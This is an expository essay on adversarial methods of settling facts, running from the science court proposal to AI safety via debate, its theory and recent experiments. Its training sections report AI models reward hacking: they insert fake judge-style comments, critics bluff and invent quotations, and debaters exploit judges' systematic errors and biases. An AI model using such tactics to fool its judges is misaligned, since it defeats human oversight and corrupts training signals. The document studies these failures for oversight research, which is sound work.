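The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a procedure of this kind for the US government in 1967. According to Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, it became the subject of a vigorous public debate in the mid-1970s, when people thought that partisan influence on science was growing. A presidential task force recommended an experiment in 1976. The court would work roughly as follows:

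1. It takes up a factual dispute that bears on a pending government decision.
2. Each side has a "case manager", an expert who supports its position and submits statements of fact.
3. At least three judges make sure that the statements contain no value judgments. The judges are scientists from neighboring fields who have no connection with the issue.
4. If one case manager challenges the other's statement, they argue about it in public.
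5. The court publishes the statements that both sides accept, along with the judges' opinions on the others.

A science court would separate the people who argue from the people who decide. On an ordinary advisory committee the same people do both, and they may prefer to hide their disagreements, as the American geneticists did in their 1956 report on radiation. The court would also stay out of policy. Kantrowitz (1977), in *Science Court Experiment*, described its purpose as finding facts so that nonscientists could make informed decisions.

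The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk doubts that facts and values can be kept apart in this way. In an interview with Undark, *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), she argued that people cannot debate the science independently of how they will use it. For example, judges ruling on whether a pesticide causes cancer must decide how much evidence is enough, which depends partly on whether a false alarm or a missed danger would be worse. She also thought the court was fairly elitist.

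Others objected to the courtroom style. Scientists organized one such court to advise the World Bank on a policy related to global warming, and a participant complained in The Scientist's *Science Court* that it was litigious and adversarial. The general reaction was lukewarm, but Kantrowitz had defenders too. *The Proposed "Science Court"*, a law review article from the 1970s, compared how science and the legal system search for truth and defended his model with some refinements.

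### A proposal for AI systems

Kantrowitz's judges would at least have been scientists. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, considered a judge who knows far less than either side. People often train AI systems by rewarding the answers they approve of, which can go wrong if they cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. The three researchers, then at OpenAI, proposed to train AI systems as follows:

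1. Two systems, Alice and Bob, see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training makes both systems better at winning.

The debates matter because of the behavior they reward in training, so afterward people can use the answers from the second step without holding a debate. Irving and colleagues based their hopes on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, but they regarded the claim as something to test in each setting.

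One example of a debate is about where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A complete answer would compare every destination in every respect, while the debate covers only one line of argument. But if both debaters choose their best replies, the result is evidence about all the arguments they left out. Similarly, an amateur can watch two professionals play one game of Go and learn something about who is stronger without understanding their moves. However, few problems naturally take the form of such a game, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes.

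### Checking a sum in 20 steps

In some cases a judge can settle an enormous question by looking at one small part of it. Imagine a list of 1,048,576 numbers, which would take a person about 12 days to add up at one per second. Alice says that the sum is 5,000,003. Bob says, correctly, that it is 5,000,000. They proceed as follows:

1. Alice states the sum of each half of the list. The judge checks that her two figures add up to 5,000,003.
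2. Because Alice's total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong too. Bob picks a half where he disagrees with her.
3. Alice splits that half in two and states the sum of each part. The judge checks the addition, and Bob picks again.
4. After 20 halvings only one number is left, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Alice says that it is 9 and Bob says that it is 6. The judge looks at the list and sees a 6.

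The judge has done 20 additions and read one number. Alice could choose where to put her error, but she could not remove it. If her total had been right, she could have given the true sums throughout, and Bob's choices would have led to a number she had stated correctly. Whichever side is honest therefore has a winning strategy. Doubling the length of the list would add only one halving.

The method works only if Bob knows the correct sums and the judge can see the last number. Irving and colleagues pointed out that people cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin. The method also depends on how the parts combine. They said it works perfectly for simple operations such as addition, but they were unsure whether it gives the right result when a judge has to weigh different kinds of evidence.

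### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to ask how hard a question such a judge could settle. They replaced the human with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that it takes at most some fixed power of the question's length in steps, such as the square or cube. This limit is strict because it rules out programs whose number of steps doubles with each added symbol. For a question 100 symbols long, the cube is a million, but 2¹⁰⁰ is more than 10³⁰.

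Longer debates let the judge settle a wider range of questions. In the table, q is the question, ∃x means "there is a statement x" and ∀y means "for every reply y".

| What the judge hears | When the answer is yes | Problems the judge can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | H(q) | P: those that a program can solve in polynomial time |
| One statement | ∃x H(q, x) | NP: those where a program can check evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time |
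| A statement and a reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, which includes all of NP |
| Polynomially many statements and replies | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE: those that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |

The proof for the last row uses an earlier result from complexity theory, that any question in PSPACE can be rewritten as a formula of this kind. Alice chooses the statements marked ∃ and tries to get a yes from H, while Bob chooses those marked ∀ and tries to get a no. If the true answer is yes, Alice has a good reply to everything Bob might say, and if it is no, Bob has a good reply to everything Alice might say. Under optimal play, the winner therefore shows the judge the right answer.

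Counting the primes below 2³⁰⁰ is a problem in PSPACE. A program could test every number and keep a running total, which needs little memory but far too much time to be practical. In a debate, Alice states the count for each half of the range, and the debate continues on one half. After 300 halvings, a single number is left for the judge to test.

Irving and colleagues called these results analogies, because no real AI system plays optimally and no human is a fixed program. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. The method of halving also fails for some processes that involve chance. Alice could present a simulated year of weather that is extremely unlikely as a whole, and Bob could not point to a false step because each day follows plausibly from the one before.

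### Obfuscated arguments

The PSPACE result also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Without it, a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument split into so many hard steps that nobody can find the flawed one. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the problem, which had arisen in earlier experiments, and illustrated it with prime numbers.

Alice might claim that 8,051 is prime. If it is not, it must have a factor between 2 and 89, so she divides these numbers into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Bob tries the numbers and finds that 83 × 97 is 8,051. He picks the range that contains 83 and wins.

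Suppose Alice makes the same claim about a 600-digit number that is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them on an ordinary computer. Bob knows that one of Alice's ranges must contain a factor, but not which one. If she offers ten ranges in each of five rounds, he has one chance in 100,000 of guessing right every time.

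If the judge ruled for Bob whenever Bob claimed that there must be a flaw somewhere, Bob could defeat any correct argument that is too long to check.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras dealt with the problem by requiring the debater who makes a claim to write out a complete argument that a human could judge, instead of letting debaters split claims repeatedly. The opponent then points to a wrong step. The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the debaters' work as well as the judge's. The researchers proved that the side with the correct answer can then expect the larger payoff, even with limited computing time.

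If debaters had to write out their arguments in full, Alice could not make her false argument, because she could not write out a check of every possible factor of a 600-digit number. But honest debaters would have to do the same. An AI that had written a large program would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

### Prover-estimator debate

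Prover-estimator debate, which researchers first proposed in 2025, lets debaters split claims again but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward that is larger on average the more closely his estimate agrees with her answer.
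2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob states how probable he thinks the subclaims are.
4. These probabilities may imply a different figure for the original claim from the one Bob gave before. If so, Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the difference and loses if she predicted the opposite.
5. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and they repeat the process with that subclaim.
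6. In the last round, the human judge rules on the small claim that remains, and Alice gains or loses according to how the ruling compares with Bob's probability.

A simple case shows why obfuscation no longer helps. Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. Alice picks one at random and says that Bob's figure is too low, and the judge rules on whether the subclaim is true. Nine times in ten it is true, and she gains 0.1, the difference between 1 and 0.9. One time in ten it is false, and she loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing. To gain on average, she would have to know which subclaim is false, or at least guess better than Bob.

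The prover bears the burden of proof, as under O'Neil's rule for the abc dispute, and does not win if neither side can find the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who can answer it with only moderately more computing power than she has. Their proof starts with a Bob who considers all possibilities equally likely. They adjust his estimates whenever Alice could distinguish them from the truth, and show that only a limited number of adjustments are needed. Each adjustment requires knowing the right answers, so nobody could construct Bob this way for a hard question. Developers would still have to find him through training.

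### When the guarantee holds

An honest Alice can rely on winning only if she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims create only moderate doubt about its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ, which is smaller for more stable arguments. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε.

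Suppose eight of 12 studies of a drug show that it works, and the claim is that most do. The claim fails if two of the eight are flawed. In the worst case, two of them always are, but nobody can tell which. Each of the eight then has a one-in-four chance of being flawed, and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. A proof with 12 steps that must all be right fails if any one of them is wrong. If exactly one step is always wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, each has a one-in-12 chance of being wrong, and ρ is 12.

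This difference affects how long training takes. The number of debates needed before training begins to favor honesty grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. Over three rounds, that is 4³ = 64 for the studies and 12³ = 1,728 for the proof. If Bob guessed which of 12 subclaims was flawed in each round, he would be right all three times about once in 1,728 attempts, so for the proof the new method is no faster than guessing.

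If Alice can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot tell such arguments from false ones, and their guarantee against a dishonest Alice does not require stability. They suggest debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

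The guarantee is also only about average rewards over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. Alice can make only a few subclaims at a time, because the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2³𐞥 for q subclaims. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

An early preprint of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of the way it defined stability. Three researchers found the error and fixed it for the present version, and they are now among the paper's authors.

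Supporting an argument with several separate pieces of evidence makes it more stable only if the errors in the evidence are independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post about the 2025 version, argues that a prover could offer evidence that passes every check for independence a judge could run, even though its errors are correlated. Its author says that no specialist has checked the argument. The worry is plausible because correlated errors also limit majority votes and panels of AI reviewers.

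### How much the judge has to read

Human judges have limited time, so it matters how much of a debate they have to look at. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this by the number of bits (single yes-or-no symbols) a judge must inspect in the question and the transcript.

In a method called cross-examination, Alice writes down every step of a calculation, and Bob points to one that he says does not follow from its inputs. If there are 1,048,576 steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means, one bit for the result Alice gave and two for the inputs. The judge can tell who is right from these 23 bits and ignores the rest of the transcript.

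The judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits to check any calculation with s steps. The same method works if the calculation is the judge's own work in a longer debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that for any problem that debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. They also prove that the judge must read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the question.

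The paper estimates that a judge must read at least about 20 bits to decide a question of a million bits. Harder problems can require more. If a judge without this method would need about a million cubed steps to decide the debate, the paper's formula gives 63 bits, which is still very few.

These results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could inspect so few bits if the debaters were weaker. Counting bits also treats every inspection as equally easy. A person can see at once that a digit is 6, but might need a week to decide whether one paragraph of a legal argument is sound.

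### When the judge makes mistakes

The judge may also get that paragraph wrong. If her mistakes are random, she can ask several times or consult other people. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because a debater can learn to exploit them.

In the example of the sum, suppose the judge misreads one 6 on the list as a 9. Alice can put her whole error there. Bob correctly traces it to that number, the judge reads a 9, and Alice wins. This lie is small, because her total is off by only 3, but in an argument where every step must be right, one misjudged step could let her win with a completely false conclusion.

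Irving discussed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). The remedy assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose a rule that picks out up to that fraction of possible questions and replace the judge's answers to them with his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size.

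It is hard to say which questions the fraction refers to. A judge who is wrong on 1% of a million ordinary questions is wrong on 10,000 of them, and a debater trained to win might steer every debate toward those. The judge could then be wrong in almost every debate despite being right on 99% of ordinary questions. A reader of the post also asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. Irving's side of the discussion offered two options: teams of experts could spend more time on a sample of questions, or developers could raise ε until debate stopped being useful and then lower it slightly. The second option would show how much error debate can tolerate, but not how much error judges make.

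In 2026, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata analyzed the problem, which they called "judge hacking". According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), their analysis showed that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and they argued that diverse juries might help. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found evidence of this risk in practice: in 121 of 196 responses, judges sided with a debater who used a biased argument.

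A jury gives only limited protection against a debater who looks for its weaknesses. If three jurors each misjudge 1% of a million questions, independently of each other, the majority will be wrong on about 300 questions, compared with 10,000 for a single juror. This helps a lot if questions arise at random, but a debater who can find those 300 still wins. If the jurors share biases, the number may hardly fall.

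### Debate and the norms of science

Debate turns some norms of science into rules of a game. The comparison below is an interpretation, not a result from research on debate.

| | Debate before a judge | A scientific community |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Gains by exposing an error | Often criticizes without pay and may risk a career |
| Rules | Fixed before the argument starts | Public, but open to challenge and slow change |
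| Verdict | The judge names a winner, and this settles the reward | Nobody has the authority to close a question for good |
| Turns | Equal for both sides | Attention depends partly on reputation and resources |
| Who decides | A judge who knows less than the debaters and whom they must not manipulate | Many experts, who can check at least some of the evidence themselves |
| Critics | Usually one | Anyone competent |
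| New evidence | None in the basic procedure | Experiments and observations |
| Time | A set number of statements | Often years or decades |

The greatest advantage of debate is that it rewards an opponent for pointing out errors. In science, errors often go uncorrected because nobody checks the claim, or because someone finds the error and is afraid to say so. In a debate, checking is the opponent's whole job, and he loses the reward if he stays silent. Debaters also get equal turns, which comes closer to Longino's ideal of equality than most seminars do. And while partners in an adversarial collaboration have to agree on what each result would mean, debaters only need to accept the judge's decision.

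Debate is weaker on independence. Irving and colleagues suggest using two copies of the same system so that the debaters are equally strong, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. But two copies are likely to share false beliefs, which neither will challenge. Debaters from different developers might share fewer errors, but it would be harder to match their strength. A scientific community does not have to choose between independence and equal strength, because it can have many critics of unequal ability.

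Debaters also cannot settle a question whose answer depends on evidence that nobody has. In October 2011, two brilliant physicists could have argued for weeks about OPERA's neutrinos without deducing that a cable was loose, because someone had to inspect it. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified, which would have been the right outcome in that debate.

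## Debate before a judge: the experiments

The theorems about debate assume debaters who argue perfectly and a judge whose mistakes are limited. Researchers have also put people and existing AI systems in these roles to see whether debate helps judges get closer to the truth.

### The standard design

Many of the experiments follow roughly the same steps:

1. The researchers pick a question with two possible answers and know which one is right.
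2. They pick a judge who knows less than the debaters. She may be a layperson or a smaller AI model, or they may hide a text from her that the debaters have read.
3. One debater argues for the right answer and the other for the wrong one. The judge then chooses.
4. Other judges go through a consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and nobody opposes him. The researchers give him the wrong answer half the time.
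5. The researchers compare how often the judges are right after a debate and after a consultancy.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy as a worst case of training AI on human approval.

Debate can beat consultancy, however, without teaching the judge anything. Suppose a judge would be right 70% of the time on her own, and an adviser who disagrees with her changes her mind half the time. She is then right 85% of the time when he argues for the right answer and 35% when he argues for the wrong one, or 60% on average if he argues for each equally often. If she ignored everything she heard in a debate, she would still be right 70% of the time, ten percentage points more than with consultancy. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore also measured how well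 judges did with no help.

### Debates about a hidden text

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues published experiments in which people debated hard reading-comprehension questions in one or two turns. According to Kenton and colleagues, these short debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues allowed longer debates and recruited skilled debaters. Of their 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had confirmed were genuine, which revealed at most about 2% of the story per round. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and debates were about a third shorter than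 consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

In 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Better debaters would make this mistake less often. In consultancies, 52% of the errors came from advisers keeping the relevant evidence from the judge, and better advisers would hide it more successfully.

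Akbir Khan and colleagues had more success with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which used the same kind of question. Without help, AI judges were right 48% of the time and human judges 60%. After debates, AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, as supporters of debate had hoped.

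Kenton and colleagues then tested AI judges on nine sets of questions, including some on mathematics, coding and logic where nothing was hidden from the judge. Judges did better after debate than after consultancy on all nine. When a text was hidden from the judge, it also did better after a debate than on its own, though not better than when it could read the text. Debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone when nothing was hidden.

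This is probably because a confirmed quotation gives the judge a new fact that she can rely on without any expertise. Debates about hidden texts work like a good discussion of a hidden profile, in which members share what only some of them know. A judge who can already see all the evidence needs help with reasoning instead, which is harder to check than a quotation.

Kenton and colleagues also let the AI systems choose which answer to defend. A lone AI adviser was as likely to convince the judge when its answer was wrong as when it was right. When the adviser faced an opponent, the judge was slightly less likely to accept its right answers but much less likely to accept its wrong ones.

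### Judges who start with a wrong belief

People who judge real disputes often have strong opinions about them, unlike readers of an unfamiliar science-fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. Two copies of GPT-4o argued about each claim and cited sources, and the participants then judged the claim. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks.

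Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Judges with mainstream views were 15 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Among skeptics, the gap was less than five points and not statistically significant.

Debate mainly helped judges keep beliefs that were already correct. When a lone adviser argued against a judge's correct belief, the judge gave it up about half the time. In debates, judges did so only 12% to 20% of the time, depending on how confident they had been.

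In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a larger experiment with 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Most participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading it.

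| What people did | Right before | Right after | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged a debate alone | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Judged a consultancy alone | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Judged a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Judged a debate, then took part in a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Judged a debate, then took part in a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
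| Discussed a debate with other people after judging it | 63.0% | 62.2% | No |
| Discussed a debate with two AI models after judging it | 54.3% | 57.1% | No |

In the last two rows, "before" means after the debate but before the discussion.

The people who judged a debate alone clearly learned something from it, but it is less clear that they ended up better informed than people who heard a single adviser. They started ten points lower than the adviser group, so they had more room to improve. The percentages imply that only about 90 people judged a debate alone and about 80 judged a consultancy, so the nine-point gap in final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

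Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. For example, someone who learns from a debate that supersonic airliners once had a real market might correctly answer a question about an accident involving one. People who answered a related question finished about as accurate as people who answered the original one, but their accuracy was not significantly better than guessing. The true difference between the two groups could also be more than ten points in either direction.

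### Several judges instead of one

For the votes in the table, Carro and colleagues calculated how groups of people who had already judged debates would have voted, using their existing verdicts rather than running separate experiments. In the weighted version, a more confident person's vote counted for more.

Most of the rise from 45.8% to 65.3% came from the debate. Individuals in the same pool were right about 61% of the time after reading a debate, so the weighted vote added about four points. Condorcet's theorem predicts a gain of about this size, since the majority of three independent judges who are each right 61% of the time would be right about 66% of the time.

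Judges' confidence was also a useful guide to which verdicts to trust. Of the verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74% were right. A developer could therefore act on the confident verdicts and send the others to experts, provided that debaters had not learned to make judges overconfident.

Panels of AI judges did not reliably benefit from a debate, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Carro and colleagues told some of the judges on each panel to hold a true general belief and others a false one. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority tended to give way during discussion, much as many of Asch's students did:

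| Panel | Minority judges with the right answer who gave it up | Minority judges with the wrong answer who corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

On the uniform panels, correct minorities changed their minds more often than mistaken ones, even though they had been more confident. When an analysis of three-judge panels took confidence into account, however, this difference was not statistically significant. On the mixed panels, mistaken minorities were more likely to change their minds. The contrast between mixed and uniform panels was significant only for panels of seven.

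Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. Requiring a uniform panel of three to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Using different models may not have caused the improvement, because the researchers also gave the judges on mixed panels different personal backgrounds. The results support the advice that AI judges should record their verdicts before they talk.

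### Judges who check and judges who defer

Debate had mixed effects on single AI judges too. Without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates, but Google's small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite statistically significant. When the researchers assigned beliefs, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly. These last results are harder to interpret because the researchers instructed each judge both to answer from an assigned point of view and to change its mind if the arguments were good enough.

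*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its version of debate, a model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a second copy of the model, the critic, says whether the solution is right and why. A weaker model then gives the verdict. In its version of consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. No model has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, so this consultancy is harder for debate to beat than the usual one.

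The researchers scored judges from 0 to 100 on how well they recognized both right and wrong solutions. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached a correct verdict to see how often it had checked the solution for itself.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
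| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the top three pairings, although the gain in the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of checking it.

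Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show which one matters more. Elasky and colleagues also warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they added mathematical problems and concluded that debate helps only when the judge is above some level of ability.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single criticism would get the same result with less effort.

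In the successful pairings, the judges scored within three points of the critics. A developer who already trusted the critic could therefore have asked it directly and skipped the judge. Debate is meant for critics that nobody can simply trust, but these critics were free to agree with the proposer and had not been trained to win.

### Persuasive tricks

A debater who wants to win may use tricks that have nothing to do with the evidence. Gefei Liu and colleagues tested four such tricks in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Each of 369 people read an AI-written debate about a detective story. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side played on people's tendency to stick with early impressions, padded its argument, used jargon or committed logical fallacies.

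The tricks moved verdicts toward the debater who used them by 8.6 percentage points on average. If people would otherwise have split evenly, about 59% would side with that debater. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

Before testing the manipulated debates on people, the researchers showed each one to six AI judges. They kept a debate only if the trick persuaded at least one judge and put none off, and otherwise generated a new version. The result therefore shows that such tricks can work on people, but it may overstate how well a typical attempt would work. However, the selection resembles training, which also favors whatever sways the judge.

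Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This difference may be due to the stories rather than the speaking order. There were only four stories, and the same side always went first in each, so the truthful side may have spoken first in the two easier ones.

People who mentioned physical evidence when they explained their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This suggests that telling judges to look for physical evidence could help them, but better judges may look for it anyway. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used a trick, and those who did were less likely to side with it.

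### Debate as a training signal

Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems, so it matters what debaters learn when rewarded for winning. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael reported early results in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). After they trained a model to win debates, judges' accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training a lone adviser to be persuasive did not raise it.

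In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more realistic test, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics with rewards from a smaller Gemini model. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is a method in which one AI system judges another's answers. Reward hacking means getting the reward without doing the task well.

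In the simplest version, a model playing Alice solved a problem and the judge decided whether her answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticized Alice's solution and gained whatever reward she lost. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments made to look like the judge's. Such comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's approval kept rising while Alice's accuracy fell.

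With Bob, the judge stayed about as reliable as before and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her directly for right answers. Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with known answers.

The two-point advantage is small, and the team's estimate of a 99.9% chance that debate had the higher peak is too confident, because the team counted several attempts at the same problem as independent. The stability matters more than this advantage, because developers without an answer key could not see when accuracy had started to fall and so would not know when to stop training.

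Debate worked only because the researchers limited Bob to between 50 and 150 words. In early trials without a limit, he swayed the judge with longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time. Accuracy then collapsed, according to a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton with the same title as the paper. Even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice had made a catastrophic error. A short limit may also prevent him from explaining a subtle mistake.

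Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, found that critics without such limits learned to attack every solution harshly, whether or not it was wrong. In a version with more turns, the critic would first agree with the solution and then condemn it in the final statement, when nobody could reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

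The solutions nevertheless kept improving. This can happen when a judge rejects too many solutions but still accepts correct ones more often than wrong ones. If a judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution receives four times as much reward on average, so training still favors correct solutions.

Wells and colleagues caution that they ran each version only once and spent more effort improving the instructions for debate than those for consultancy. They also used easier problems and a different judge than the Google DeepMind team did, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from the word limits.

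### Where the results conflict

The two training experiments agree more than they seem to, because critics learned to manipulate the judge in both. The Google DeepMind team, however, found a way to limit the damage. How much this manipulation matters depends on what debate is used for. Brown-Cohen and Kenton would keep only Alice's first answer after training, so they can tolerate a critic who lies if this makes her answers better. A government that held a science court would rely on the verdict itself, so a judge who rejected most correct claims would be useless to it.

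The value of rebuttals is also disputed. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing, whereas the Google DeepMind team found that a reply from Alice kept a deliberately weakened judge more reliable. The critics' behavior probably explains the difference. Elasky and colleagues' critics rarely invented objections, so there was little to rebut. In the DeepMind experiment, Bob learned to bluff and make up quotations when the judge was weak, and Alice could expose him if she could reply.

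Researchers do not yet agree on whether the critic needs training. In the Google DeepMind team's early trials, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, imitated training with less computation by generating many solutions and criticisms and looking at which ones the judge favored. They found that criticism improved accuracy but choosing more persuasive criticisms added little. Their method cannot reveal tricks that a model would discover only through long training, which may be one reason for the difference.

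People gained from debate in Carro and colleagues' experiment while most AI judges did not, perhaps because the people knew less to begin with. Without assigned beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 were already right about 85% of the time. Debate may also work best when the debaters know more than the judge, but not so much more that she cannot follow them. This would fit the tiny Gemma model's decline, but Carro and colleagues did not vary the gap in ability while holding everything else constant. Another possible reason is that AI models have been trained far more to answer questions than to judge debates.

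### Questions without a known answer

Researchers can score judges only on questions with known answers, which limits what the experiments can show about disputed questions. The debaters in the hidden-text experiments also had the decisive evidence, whereas scientists in a dispute often do not.

Fact-checkers who relied on scientific articles supplied the answer key for the COVID-19 claims. The experiment therefore measured whether debate moved laypeople toward what experts had published. It could not show whether debate would help when experts are divided or have made the same mistake. These experiments also do not test how a judge should decide how much evidence is enough.

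Answer keys also help researchers repair a faulty procedure. Because the Google DeepMind team knew the right answers, it could see that accuracy collapsed when Bob wrote without a limit. On an open scientific question, Bob's success might have looked like good criticism. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge in place of an answer key, but that judge may make the same mistakes as the weaker one.

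Replications could be used to test debate on questions whose answers are not known until after the judge decides. Before anyone repeats a published study, two AI systems could argue about whether its finding will hold up. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters like those in the SCORE program to read the debate, hear one adviser or see only the original paper, then score their forecasts when the results came in. This would be slow and expensive, and a replication can give the wrong answer, but neither the debaters nor the researchers could know the result in advance.
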